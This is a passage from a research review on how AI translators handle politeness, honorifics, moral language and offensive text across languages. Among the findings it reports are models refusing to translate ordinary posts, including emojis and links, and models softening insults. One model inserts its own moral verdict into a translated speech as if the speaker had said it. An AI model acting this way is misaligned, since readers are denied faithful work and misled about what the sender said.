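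The other danger is stereotyping. The etiquette prompt described Japan as "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist", and two native speakers with expertise in business communication had checked it. That description may be fair on average, but it would be applied equally to a ministry and to a start-up whose founder goes by a first name. The researchers also looked in the translations for much the same features that the prompt had requested, so the rising counts mainly show that GPT-4.5 follows instructions. The study had no emails on the same subjects by Japanese employees, which would be needed to tell whether the translations were too deferential. The ratings give no sign that they were, but they average over readers with different workplaces.

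Tenzer and colleagues propose that translation tools offer a "culture-aware" setting or a "Japanese workplace" profile. This would help people who can't write a prompt for this themselves, but it would also apply one company's idea of Japanese manners to everyone who used it. Some tests have the same problem. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a Japanese benchmark whose wrong answers include direct refusals, on the grounds that they are socially inappropriate in the situations given. Training a model to do well on this benchmark would teach it to hint, even when it writes for people who want to be direct.

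A translation tool could avoid much of this by asking the sender. The hospital interpreter Christie asked Paula whether she wanted to mention the baby's weight before raising it with the doctor. The tool could likewise tell the American that a Japanese employee might apologize here and let the American decide whether to add an apology. It could choose suffixes and verb endings without asking.

The study tested only GPT-4.5, which is no longer a leading model, and only translation from English into Japanese. It used five invented emails, all from a subordinate to a superior, and translated each one once per prompt. *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2026) covers six status relationships and reports that current models still have trouble with cultural nuance, but the models it tested wrote emails rather than translating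 them.

### Korean and Javanese honorifics

Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten AI translators on film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. One of the ten, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also wrote yes-or-no questions for each line and marked all the translations, including its own. Haznitrama and Oh compared its marks with those of other models and found no sign that it favoured its own translations. Translations into Korean passed, on average, 83.2% of the questions about meaning, 66.8% of those about tone and intention, and 55.6% of those about honorifics and social fit.

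A translation can also fail by being too formal. In one line translated from Indonesian into Korean, a character tells Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate used a formal Korean verb ending, and the judge passed the translation on only 2 of 23 questions because it was too cold for the scene. The same translation scored in the top quarter on a standard automatic measure of translation quality.

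The low score for honorifics is partly due to errors by the AI judge. When Haznitrama and Oh used native speakers' judgments to correct the scores, the overall rate for Korean rose from 61% to 80%, and the correction was smallest for meaning. Another study, *LoCar* (2026), found that AI judges confuse two neighbouring Korean levels of politeness, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. The judges' agreement with people rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when a simple program checked the verb endings.

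Haznitrama and Oh also compared prompts on a harder set of lines. The pass rate for translations into Korean was 32.1% with a literal prompt, 35.8% when the prompt also described the scene, 49.1% with a prompt that specified audience, tone and purpose, and 52.4% with one that included notes on the two cultures. The literal prompts included instructions not to adapt tone or register, but the questions tested both, and the culture notes were also used to write the questions. This may partly explain why the effect looks much bigger than in the Japanese emails. The benefit also depended on the model. Across all four languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.3% to 75.2%, while the small model Tiny Aya rose only from 25.9% to 30.2%.

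The prompt with culture notes told the translator not to "over-localize" and to put any added explanation in brackets. Brackets let the recipient distinguish the translator's words from the sender's, like the notes House recommends for folk tales. They would not work for an apology, which counts only if the sender makes it.

Javanese has four main levels of politeness, which differ even in everyday words. "Eat" is *mangan* in Ngoko, the plain level for equals and inferiors, *nedha* in the more formal Krama, and *dhahar* in the respectful versions of both. Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, had models translate into each level from Indonesian, which lacks such a system. On a measure of overlap with a human translation, GPT-4o scored 27.8 for Ngoko and between 14 and 16 for the other three levels. Models also defaulted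 to Ngoko when writing conversations, for example between a student and a teacher. Giving them guidelines on when to use each level did not reliably help.

Farhansyah and colleagues attribute this to training data, since most existing Javanese text is in Ngoko. If so, a model can make Javanese less deferential without any American influence, by defaulting to the level most common in its training data. These models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

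### From Japanese into English

A translator into English has the opposite problem, because the original is deferential and English has few ways to show it. Fong and Hayashi, in *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation*, tested both directions in 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In one business conversation, a speaker answers a question with a humble form of "I think so". Llama translated this as "Yes, I do", which is confident and rather American. When the prompt combined instructions on context, formality and North American culture, it wrote "Yes, I believe I do", which keeps a little of the humility.

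Such successes were unpredictable. For business conversations, the basic prompt got the best automatic scores in both directions, but those scores are a poor guide. In one conversation, a speaker says they were born in Japan but lived abroad, and the other asks where. The full prompt translated the question as "where did you move to?" and the basic prompt as "where did you go?". Fong and Hayashi preferred the full prompt's version, but the automatic measure scored the basic prompt's version higher. When they read a sample themselves, they still found that the mix of errors hardly changed from prompt to prompt. Unnatural style made up 46% of the errors into Japanese and 26% of those into English. In an earlier study of ChatGPT, Sutanto, Gatti De Giacomo and colleagues could not establish that enhanced prompts produced better translations from Japanese into English than simple ones.

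English also requires subjects that Japanese leaves out. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that systems often guess them wrongly, giving people the wrong pronoun or confusing who did what to whom. Japanese listeners also use a range of words to show that they are following, from *hai* and *ee* to *sō desu ne* ("that's right") and *naruhodo* ("I see"). Fong and Hayashi found that Llama translated many of these as "yeah".

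Losses like these could make convergence one-sided. With a plain prompt, Ogawa sees Megan's use of first names and her early thanks, but Megan may see little of Ogawa's deference. Japanese readers would then encounter American norms more often than Americans encounter Japanese ones, and if readers adopted what they saw, the change would mostly be in Japanese. The evidence for this imbalance comes from different models and different kinds of text, so a proper test would use one system to translate the same pair's emails in both directions.

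## Politeness scores before and after translation

In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured politeness before and after translation in both directions, using six translation systems. In their opening example, an American writes, "After class today, I chatted with Eric, my professor." On a scale from 0 (rude) to 1 (polite), the English scores 0.631. The Japanese translation keeps the bare first name and scores 0.142.

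### A scorer for each language

The politeness ratings come from *Comparing Styles across Languages* (Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues, 2023). The dataset contains 22,800 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, split equally among English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Three native speakers rated each comment on a five-point scale. The ratings show why one scorer would not work for all four languages. "Please" is a strong sign of politeness in Japanese but not in the other three. For example, raters found "This has been debated to death; please read the archives" quite rude. Yes-or-no questions seem polite in English and slightly rude in Chinese.

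Havaldar and colleagues used these comments, along with texts that native speakers had rated for intimacy (how emotionally close the writer and reader seem) and formality, to train 14 scorers, one for each combination of language and style. Each scorer is a language model that reads a text and predicts the rating native speakers would give it. The alignment score of a translation system is then

*A* = *r*(*C*₁(*x*), *C*₂(*T*(*x*)))

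Here *x* stands for the original messages and *T*(*x*) for their translations. *C*₁ is the scorer for the sender's language, and *C*₂ is the scorer for the reader's. The correlation between the originals' scores and the translations' scores, *r*, is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

A high score is close to Nida's ideal of an equivalent response, and scorers trained on native speakers' ratings can measure that equivalence at least roughly.

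### Results by system and language

Google Translate had the highest average alignment, 0.58, followed by GPT-3.5 (0.51), GPT-4 (0.49), Llama 3.2 (0.48), NLLB (0.45) and Gemma (0.37). The language models received only a plain request to translate. The next table gives Google Translate's alignment by target language, averaged over the source languages.

| Translated into | Politeness | Intimacy | Formality |
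|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 0.59 | 0.61 | – |
| French | – | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Italian | – | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | – | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Japanese | 0.47 | – | – |
| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.37 | – |

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that alignment is worst for translation into non-Western languages, which they take to include Brazilian Portuguese. This holds for politeness in Japanese and for intimacy in Chinese and Portuguese, but not for formality. Portuguese has the best formality score of the four target languages, and the weak formality results are for translation out of Portuguese.

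GPT-4's alignment for politeness was 0.55 from Japanese into English but 0.31 from English into Japanese. English readers of its translations could therefore tell more polite Japanese writers from less polite ones better than Japanese readers could do the same for American writers. This imbalance is the reverse of what Llama's handling of humble phrases might suggest. According to *JP-TL-Bench*, systems translating from English often choose a level of Japanese that is too casual or misapply honorifics, which may explain the difference.

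But a high correlation doesn't mean the translator kept all of the politeness. If GPT-4 made every Japanese message half as deferential, the correlation would not change.

### Four messages about a date

Suppose someone on Wikipedia receives four messages about a date in an article, and two translators put them into another language. The scores below are invented.

| Message | Original | Translator A | Translator B |
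|---|---|---|---|
| "This is garbage. Change it back." | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| "Why did you change the date?" | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| "I think the old date may be right." | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| "Thank you so much for fixing this!" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with original | | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Translator A moves every score halfway toward 0.5. The scores keep their order and relative distances, so they correlate perfectly with the originals, but their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary, is halved. The insult now sounds curt and the thanks sound lukewarm. This neutralization doesn't lower the alignment score.

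Translator B keeps the full range of politeness scores but gives them to the wrong messages. The question about the date becomes the rudest of the four, and the mild disagreement becomes more polite than the thanks. The alignment score reflects this mismatch, but the standard deviation does not. A uniform shift doesn't change the correlation, so a translator who added 0.1 to every message's politeness score would still get a perfect 1.

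### The narrower range of translated politeness

Havaldar and colleagues compared how much politeness scores varied in native speakers' comments and in translations from English. In comments by native speakers of Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the standard deviations were 0.23, 0.20 and 0.20. In translations into those languages, they were 0.17, 0.09 and 0.13. Some of the native speakers' comments scored below 0.1 or above 0.9. Translations rarely did, and their scores clustered around the middle. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that language models bias translations toward neutrality.

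The politeness ratings of the English originals varied about as much as those of comments in the other languages. Their standard deviation was 0.88 on the original scale from −2 to 2, or 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1. The difference between Spanish people's comments and the translations of Americans' comments therefore didn't arise because the English originals were milder.

A more serious problem is that the native comments apparently kept their existing human ratings, while a model scored the translations, which had none. The standard deviations for native text match those of the human ratings in the 2023 dataset, which were 0.93, 0.82 and 0.80 on the longer scale. Such a model's scores usually vary less than the ratings it was trained on, because its predictions stay close to the average when it is uncertain.

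One can estimate how much less. If a scorer's errors are unrelated to its predictions, the standard deviation of the predictions is

√(SD² − RMSE²)

SD is the standard deviation of the human ratings, and RMSE (root mean square error) is the typical size of the scorer's errors. For Japanese, SD is 0.205 and RMSE is 0.160, which gives an estimate of about 0.13. The table shows the same estimate for all three languages.

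| Language | Native text, human ratings | Native text, estimated scorer output | Translations from English | GPT-4's translations from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

On this estimate, the scorer alone could account for all of the narrowing in Spanish and nearly all of it in Chinese, but the Japanese translations still vary about 30% less than native text would. Havaldar and colleagues give separate figures for GPT-4's translations, which vary roughly 15% to 25% less than the estimate in all three languages. So some neutralization probably remains, but much less than the published comparison suggests.

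Even this remainder is uncertain, because the scorers were trained only on native text. Havaldar and colleagues also converted the comments into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. Translated comments were further from native comments of the same politeness (2.3 to 2.7 units) than polite comments were from rude ones in the same language (2.0). The scorers may default to middling scores for such unfamiliar text.

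Running the native comments through the same scorers would be an easy first check. To settle the matter, researchers would need native speakers to rate native comments along with AI and human translations of the same English comments, mixed together and unlabeled. They would need the human translations because people also moderate what they translate, as the interpreters in the European Parliament did. Comstock and colleagues compared human and machine translations by counting words of certainty and doubt, but nobody seems to have made that comparison for the range of politeness.

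If the narrowing is real, it would do little to bring average norms closer together. The English comments average about 0.51, so moving each one toward 0.5 barely changes the average. Japanese readers would encounter fewer very rude and very effusive Americans, and might conclude that Americans are more even-tempered than they are. If readers adopted anything from the translated comments, it would be a narrower range of expression.

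### What quality metrics miss

Developers designed the usual metrics of translation quality mainly to catch errors of meaning. A translation that turns "idiotic" into "unwise" keeps most of the meaning and reads well. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, 2021) examines how well such metrics detect mistranslated sentiment when it is the only error. It finds that adding a measure of sentiment brought some of them closer to human judgment.

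Havaldar and colleagues tested two newer metrics. CometKiwi is a model trained to predict human quality ratings, and GEMBA uses a language model to grade the translation. The two metrics mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.89 for five of the six systems. Neither tracked the alignment score, since only three of the twelve correlations with it were statistically significant, and all three were negative.

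Some metrics even penalize a better tone. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) gave models instructions about the audience and purpose of each text. An AI judge, checked against native speakers' ratings, rated the translations as better suited to their readers, but their scores fell on two standard metrics. One of these, chrF++, counts the letter sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. Many of the references were rather formal, so a casual translation of a casual message lost points. Human ratings of meaning can also miss tone. A Khmer speaker gave one translation 100 out of 100 for meaning but 50 for suitability, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

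Haznitrama and Oh found that standard metrics are useful for identifying badly garbled translations but much less useful for telling fluent ones apart, which matters more as systems improve. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations in the top quarter on a given metric, 10% to 12% passed 60% or fewer of the questions about meaning, tone and social fit, while 62% to 70% of those in the bottom quarter passed at least 90%. A developer who chose translations by such a metric would discard many good ones.

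Safety tests have a similar gap. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, distinguishes added toxicity, where the translation contains more profanity or hateful language than the original, from deleted toxicity, where it contains less. It calls both critical but focuses on added toxicity because users seem to mind it more. That priority makes sense for someone whose harmless message might come out obscene, but a translator that weakened every insult would do very well on a test for added toxicity.

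### Showing the translator native examples

Havaldar and colleagues also propose a remedy, called RASTA, which shows the translator how native speakers write at the intended level of politeness. For a polite English message going into Japanese, it works as follows:

1. Average the embeddings of polite English comments, of polite Japanese comments, and of Japanese translations of polite English comments.
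2. Calculate the shift from polite English to polite native Japanese, and subtract the shift from polite English to its Japanese translations.
3. Add the result to the embedding of the new message.
4. Find the five native Japanese comments whose embeddings are most similar to this adjusted one.
5. Give GPT-4 the message, its politeness score and the five comments, and ask for a translation with the same score.

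In step 2 the English average cancels out. With μ for an average embedding,

[μ(Japanese) − μ(English)] − [μ(translated) − μ(English)] = μ(Japanese) − μ(translated)

The adjustment is therefore simply the difference between native and translated Japanese at the same level of politeness.

Havaldar and colleagues compared this method with a plain request and with a longer prompt in which they explained the problem and told GPT-4 to preserve the style. The table gives the average alignment.

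| Style | Plain request | Told to preserve style | RASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Intimacy | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Formality | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Politeness in translations into Japanese improved the most, from 0.39 to 0.55 with the longer prompt and 0.70 with RASTA. For intimacy, RASTA was barely better than the longer prompt. RASTA also widened the range of politeness in GPT-4's translations to 0.18 in Spanish, 0.13 in Japanese and 0.15 in Chinese. These ranges are still narrower than those of human ratings of native text, but the scorers would probably give native text about the same ranges, so RASTA may have removed most of the real neutralization.

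In a good example, a Portuguese speaker warns someone not to imagine that a man will leave his partner for them. GPT-4's plain translation begins "Don't be under the illusion", which is much more formal than the original. With RASTA, it begins "Don't kid yourself". A less convincing example is a Japanese editor's comment, which scores 0.25 for politeness and includes a complaint about being asked to remove something. The plain translation has "I'm in trouble if I'm asked to remove it" and scores 0.566 overall, while RASTA's version has "It is rather inconvenient" and scores 0.277, though few English speakers would find it so much ruder.

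The test also favored RASTA, which gave GPT-4 the original's politeness score, an instruction to match it, and five examples from the same collection used to train the scorers. The longer prompt had neither the score nor the examples, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. Testing GPT-4 with only the score would be easy.

Human raters found a smaller advantage for RASTA. For each of six combinations of language and style, three bilingual speakers compared RASTA's translations of 30 texts with those from the longer prompt. The majority preferred RASTA's translations 61% of the time for politeness and 63% for formality. For a single language and style, that is 18 to 20 of the 30 texts, which could easily be chance, though the total of 112 out of 180 probably isn't. Agreement among the raters was weak.

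The method worked less well with Llama 3.2, which copied details from the examples into its translations. Its alignment for politeness rose from 0.52 to 0.63, but its GEMBA score fell from 90 to 85 for politeness and from 86 to 63 for intimacy.

### Evidence from 2026

The systems in this study date from 2022 to 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated its measurement of range with current ones. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, looked for something similar in fiction, though also with older or small models. They took the 20 most emotionally intense sentences in a published Italian translation of part of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, and checked whether translations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral were about as intense. Each system matched only five or six of them. (The paper gives these as 38% and 46%, which would be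 correct for 13 sentences, not 20.)

The choice of sentences could explain this apparent neutralization. The 20 sentences were those where this translator had used the strongest words, and another human translator would probably have been milder in many of them too. Even after professional translators had edited the AI versions, only four to eight sentences matched. In a larger test on a million tokens (words and parts of words) of Italian science fiction, two small systems used more emotional vocabulary than the originals.

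Haznitrama and Oh found that scores in Korean fell from meaning to tone to social fit, including for all ten of their more recent systems. This doesn't show that the systems neutralize tone, because a translation can fail on tone by being too strong as well as too weak.

Merx and colleagues found signs that open models from 2025 and 2026 default to a bland style when translating. In one example, a woman sarcastically writes "I am glad that you agree" to a friend. Without instructions, a model translated this into French as a flat statement of pleasure, using the formal *vous*. When the instructions described it as a casual, sarcastic message between friends, the model wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement* ("Oh, great that you agree, after all"). Instructions helped most with conversation and social media and least with how-to guides. Merx and colleagues suggest that models default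 to the written style that dominates their training data.

Their results also cast some doubt on retrieval. For a mid-sized model, instructions raised suitability by 11.1 points out of 100, while five retrieved examples raised it by only 2.9. But those examples matched the topic of the text, whereas RASTA also looks for the right level of politeness, so the comparison doesn't directly test RASTA's retrieval. The AI judge also saw the instructions every time, so a model translating without them lost points for missing a tone it hadn't been told to use.

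The model could often have inferred the tone from the surrounding paragraph. When Merx and colleagues had Gemma 4 read that paragraph and write its own instructions before translating, it achieved 80% of the improvement that came from instructions a person had checked. Including the paragraph in the request without this step helped very little.

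## Moral language in posts translated from English to Polish

A translation can lose some of a message's politeness and still keep its moral point. If someone posts that marriage is sacred, a clumsy Polish version might sound stiff or rude, but readers will probably still see that the writer believes this. The best evidence that moral content survives AI translation comes from *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), in which Skórski used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish.

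### Five moral foundations

Skórski used Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham. According to the theory, people everywhere share a few basic kinds of moral intuition, but cultures and individuals weigh them differently. The example posts are Skórski's.

| Foundation | Concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Compassion, preventing harm | "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" |
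| Fairness | Justice, rights, equal treatment | "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income" |
| Loyalty | Solidarity with one's group | "Stand with our troops" |
| Authority | Respect for order, rank and duty | "Respect your elders" |
| Sanctity | Purity, avoiding degradation | "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" |

Care and fairness mainly protect individuals, while the other three protect groups. Collectivist cultures, religious people and conservatives tend to give those three more weight.

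Critics object that psychologists developed these categories largely with Western, English-speaking participants, so they may not fit morality elsewhere. The theory's proponents later suggested liberty as a sixth foundation, and a 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality (getting what one has earned). The split matters for translation because a translator into Polish often has to choose between *sprawiedliwy* ("just") and *uczciwy* ("honest") for the English "fair". Either choice would probably leave a post in the fairness category, even if it changed what the writer was demanding.

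### The four checks

Trained annotators had already labelled the English posts for the five moral foundations. The 17,886 Reddit posts are about everyday moral conflicts and about US and French politics. The 33,858 tweets come from seven collections, including ones about Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and a hurricane, and one of hate speech. Claude translated all the posts for about $200.

Skórski first measured how close each translation was to its original using LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in many languages into embeddings. Each score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The average was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for randomly paired sentences, and researchers often treat 0.80 as strong agreement. However, about one in twenty of the tweets about the Baltimore protests scored 1.000, presumably because they were almost entirely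 hashtags, names and links, which Claude had been told to leave unchanged.

The second check, centered kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the English posts with the pattern among their Polish translations. If two posts are close in English, their translations should be close too. The Polish posts scored 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

For the third check, Claude Sonnet itself audited about 200 translations from each of the ten collections. It found no problems in 94.6% of them. Another 3.9% had minor faults, such as softened tone or inconsistent slang, and 1.5% had errors, such as a reversed meaning or an unnecessary refusal to translate.

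The last check was whether a classifier could still find the moral content after translation. Skórski trained one classifier on the English posts and another on the Polish ones, both with the original English labels, and compared their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen post with a label higher than a randomly chosen post without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

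| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

Most of these gaps are between 0.01 and 0.02, and some are smaller. For example, if the English classifier ranks 85 out of 100 pairs of posts correctly, the Polish one ranks about 84 correctly. With a larger model retrained in full on each language, the gaps were also below 0.02 in the examples Skórski reports.

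Authority has the largest gap in both sets of posts. Skórski attributes this to real differences in how Poles express authority, but no Poles wrote or labelled any of the posts. More likely, the translations lost something or LaBSE represents Polish less well than English. If LaBSE causes the gap, the translations may be even better than the table suggests.

### Slang, vulgarity and dialect

The translations were weakest where the English was furthest from standard. The largest drop in AUROC, from 0.875 to 0.828, was for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter. Those tweets also had the lowest share of problem-free translations, 91%. Skórski attributes such results to African American English, which a translator into Polish has to paraphrase. However, the checks differ somewhat on which tweets were hard to translate. The hurricane tweets had the lowest average similarity (0.84) but tied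 for the judge's highest mark, 9.5 out of 10.

Even in English, the main classifier could barely detect moral content in hate speech, which should have been the hardest test. Its AUROC for care was 0.506 in English and 0.510 in Polish, so the tiny gap shows only that it performed near chance in both languages. Full retraining gave a slightly better test for fairness, with an AUROC of about 0.68 and a gap of 0.006.

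Some translations were ruder than the original. On a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, a poster asked about "sleeping with" a woman to break up a couple. Claude translated this as *przeleciałem ją*, which is much coarser. The act is the same, but the writer sounds more callous in Polish, and readers might well judge him more harshly.

The prompts may have encouraged this. They included an instruction for Claude to preserve slang, vulgarity and aggression exactly, and gave *kurwa*, a strong Polish swear word, as the translation of "wtf". In the example for tweets, a complaint about powerful men ends in "smh" ("shaking my head"), but the sample translation ends in *no kurwa*, which is far stronger and breaks the prompt's rule to leave "smh" unchanged.

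### Where the checks are blind

Skórski describes the four methods as independent, but three of them use LaBSE. Its developers trained it to represent a sentence and its translation similarly, so it probably gives little weight to the differences in tone that translators often introduce.

The classifiers could also miss a consistent mistranslation. Suppose Claude always translated "disgusting" with a Polish word meaning "improper". The Polish classifier, trained on these translations, would learn that "improper" is a sign of moral condemnation, so its AUROC might not fall even though Polish readers would get a milder message. Testing the English-trained classifier on the Polish posts without retraining would be more likely to reveal the change.

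A classifier can also do well partly by recognizing the topic. On Reddit, AUROC for sanctity in English was higher for all the posts together (0.766) than for any of the three collections separately (0.698 to 0.741). More training data may explain some of this. But annotators marked sanctity more often in everyday conflicts than in politics, so recognizing the type of post would also help, and the type should still be easy to recognize after translation.

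More importantly, the study leaves out Polish readers. Finding "authority" in both versions of a post doesn't mean that a Pole would agree with the American annotators about what is wrong in it, or how wrong it is. Skórski suggests that Polish speakers trained in the theory relabel a sample. It would also be worth asking them how strongly each post condemns someone, since the five categories don't measure this.

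The audit is the only check that looked directly at tone, and in it Claude Sonnet judged its own output, though Skórski reports that a person validated the scores. The result shows what a good model does with prompts refined over several rounds, not what someone gets by pressing a "translate" button. Without a comparison to a plain prompt, there is no way to tell how much the instructions helped.

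Polish may also be one of the easier languages to translate moral language into. Its seven grammatical cases, which Skórski cites as making it demanding, have little to do with moral vocabulary. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated an English dictionary of moral words into five languages and checked it by translating the words back. Average similarity was 0.81 for Hindi and 0.78 for Russian, but only 0.68 for Arabic. These scores are for single words, so they can't be compared with Skórski's 0.89, but they suggest that moral vocabulary doesn't translate equally well into every language.

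If the Polish translations are as faithful as they seem, their readers get American moral arguments much as Americans made them. The post about healthcare and income is still part of an American debate, and #BLM stays in English. This is carry-over, which closes the gap between two cultures fastest in the simple model of uptake. Skórski's results are evidence against AI distorting moral content, but they give no reason to doubt that AI translation will spread that content.

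### Refusals to translate offensive text

Developers train most chatbots to avoid harmful language, and some chatbots also avoid it when they translate. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined eight language models' entries in a translation competition. When a model produced something other than a plain translation, it was most often a refusal. Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for 3%. Claude 3.5 was the most sensitive to harmful or copyrighted text, while GPT-4 almost never refused. Some refusals had nothing to do with offence, such as refusals to translate emojis and web links.

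Asking a model to keep the swearing can make it more likely to refuse to translate a post. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, refused up to 3% of social media posts with a plain prompt and up to 8% when told to preserve profanity. The instructions probably drew its attention to the offensive words.

Further training can stop these refusals. For *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta retrained the same Llama model on translation examples, because moderators need to know what toxic posts say. Refusals fell in all 17 languages. In five of the languages, people checked samples of posts that the original model had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

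Newer models don't all refuse less. In Skórski's hate-speech collection, refusals and other serious errors together affected only 1.5% of the audited tweets. But *Lost – or Filtered – in Translation*, a talk given in July 2026, reported that early versions of Google's Gemini softened hate speech when translating English subtitles into Italian, while the latest versions tested refused to translate it. Google Translate left the hate speech unchanged. The summary of the talk gives no counts.

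### Softened insults and swearing

Softening may be more common than refusal, and it is harder to notice because nothing is visibly missing. The clearest measurement comes from paraphrasing within English. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini paraphrase sentences containing slurs and slang, without telling it to change the tone. Ten linguists rated a sample of originals and paraphrases as formal, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which were which. Taboo sentences became 1.7 levels milder on average, and only 15.6% stayed taboo. The model refused 232 of 70,041 requests, or 0.3%.

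A sentence rated taboo can only keep that rating or get a milder one, so disagreement among raters would by itself produce some of this drop. But informal sentences, which could have become more or less formal, also became more formal on average. GPT-4o mini therefore seems to soften language, at least in English.

Ferrara and colleagues also used six open models as raters. In the ratings from three of them, the taboo sentences fell by less than one level. This is a reason for caution about Skórski's audit, although those models were much smaller than Claude Sonnet.

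Machine translators can soften language in the same way. In one French post that Nishimwe and colleagues tested, the writer complains of a headache and uses a vulgar expression for a nasty awakening. Google's small model Gemma 2 9B translated the expression as "a rough awakening". When instructed to keep profanity, it wrote "a shitty wake-up". The same kind of instruction worked less well on a tweet warning people not to "fuck with" America. Gemma's first German translation used a word for "disturb". With the instruction, it translated the swear word literally, which is suitably rude but isn't the German idiom. Gemma also sometimes added swear words that the original didn't contain.

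Giving the model examples doesn't always solve this either. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, gave GPT-4o mini carefully chosen examples of how to keep the harmful tone of posts in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. On a five-point scale for meaning and tone, people rated its translations 4.09 in Malay and 3.83 in Chinese, but 2.49 in Tamil, where they noticed softened insults and polite substitutes. The example translations, which people had selected or written, scored only 3.30 in Tamil, so part of the difficulty may lie in translating Singlish into Tamil, or in how the two Tamil raters scored.

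*Omnilingual MT* reports that translation systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the original, but its test for added toxicity would not flag softened insults like these.

Human translators also soften language, as the interpreters in the European Parliament did, and AI doesn't always soften it more than they do. *Netflix versus Google Translate* (Alshalan, Farghal and Haider, 2025) compared Arabic translations of 110 crude expressions from *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Google Translate toned down 91% of them, while Netflix's subtitles toned down 58% and left out another 15%. Google Translate may have learned to do this from Arabic translations by people, though the comparison can't show this.

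Indonesian subtitles gave the opposite result. *A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* found that, in two films, Disney+ most often deleted swearing and taboo expressions, while ChatGPT most often kept them. Changing the prompts made little difference. If Disney+ replaced its subtitlers with ChatGPT, Indonesian viewers would read more American swearing.

### Moral comments from the translator

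An AI translator can also add a moral judgment of its own. The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* describes this from experience translating news from around the world. In its example, a Russian official says Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis, and the model adds, as if it were part of the speech, that this is a false justification for the invasion. A reader would think the official had admitted to lying. The post is undated and gives no figure for how often this happened.

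Models seem to rarely add unrequested comments to ordinary posts. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a model rewrote 17,495 posts in standard English and added comments to five, including one explaining that "ion" means "I don't". A safety filter blocked ten posts, mostly for violent insults or sexual content about minors.

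## Moral verdicts and stated values when the prompt changes language

A translator that adds a moral comment is overstepping, but a system that gives advice can hardly avoid moral judgment. Suppose Hiroshi Ogawa asks an AI assistant whether Megan let the team down by missing the dinner, and Megan asks it whether a manager should expect employees to give up an evening. The assistant can't answer either without some view of what employees owe their team. Even summarizing their emails takes judgment, because the assistant has to decide whether to mention Megan's earlier plans. If Ogawa asks in Japanese and Megan in English, the assistant may apply a different standard to each of them.

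In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o read a description of a friend and rated how depressed the friend was and how likely it was to recommend a therapist. Its depression ratings were nearly the same in English (68.2) and Chinese (66.7), but it rated itself more likely to recommend a therapist in English (81.2) than in Chinese (72.3). It rated a friend described as a Chinese speaker living in China about two points more depressed than one described as an English speaker living in the United States. So writing to the model in Chinese didn't have the same effect as telling it that the friend was Chinese.

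### The paternity test

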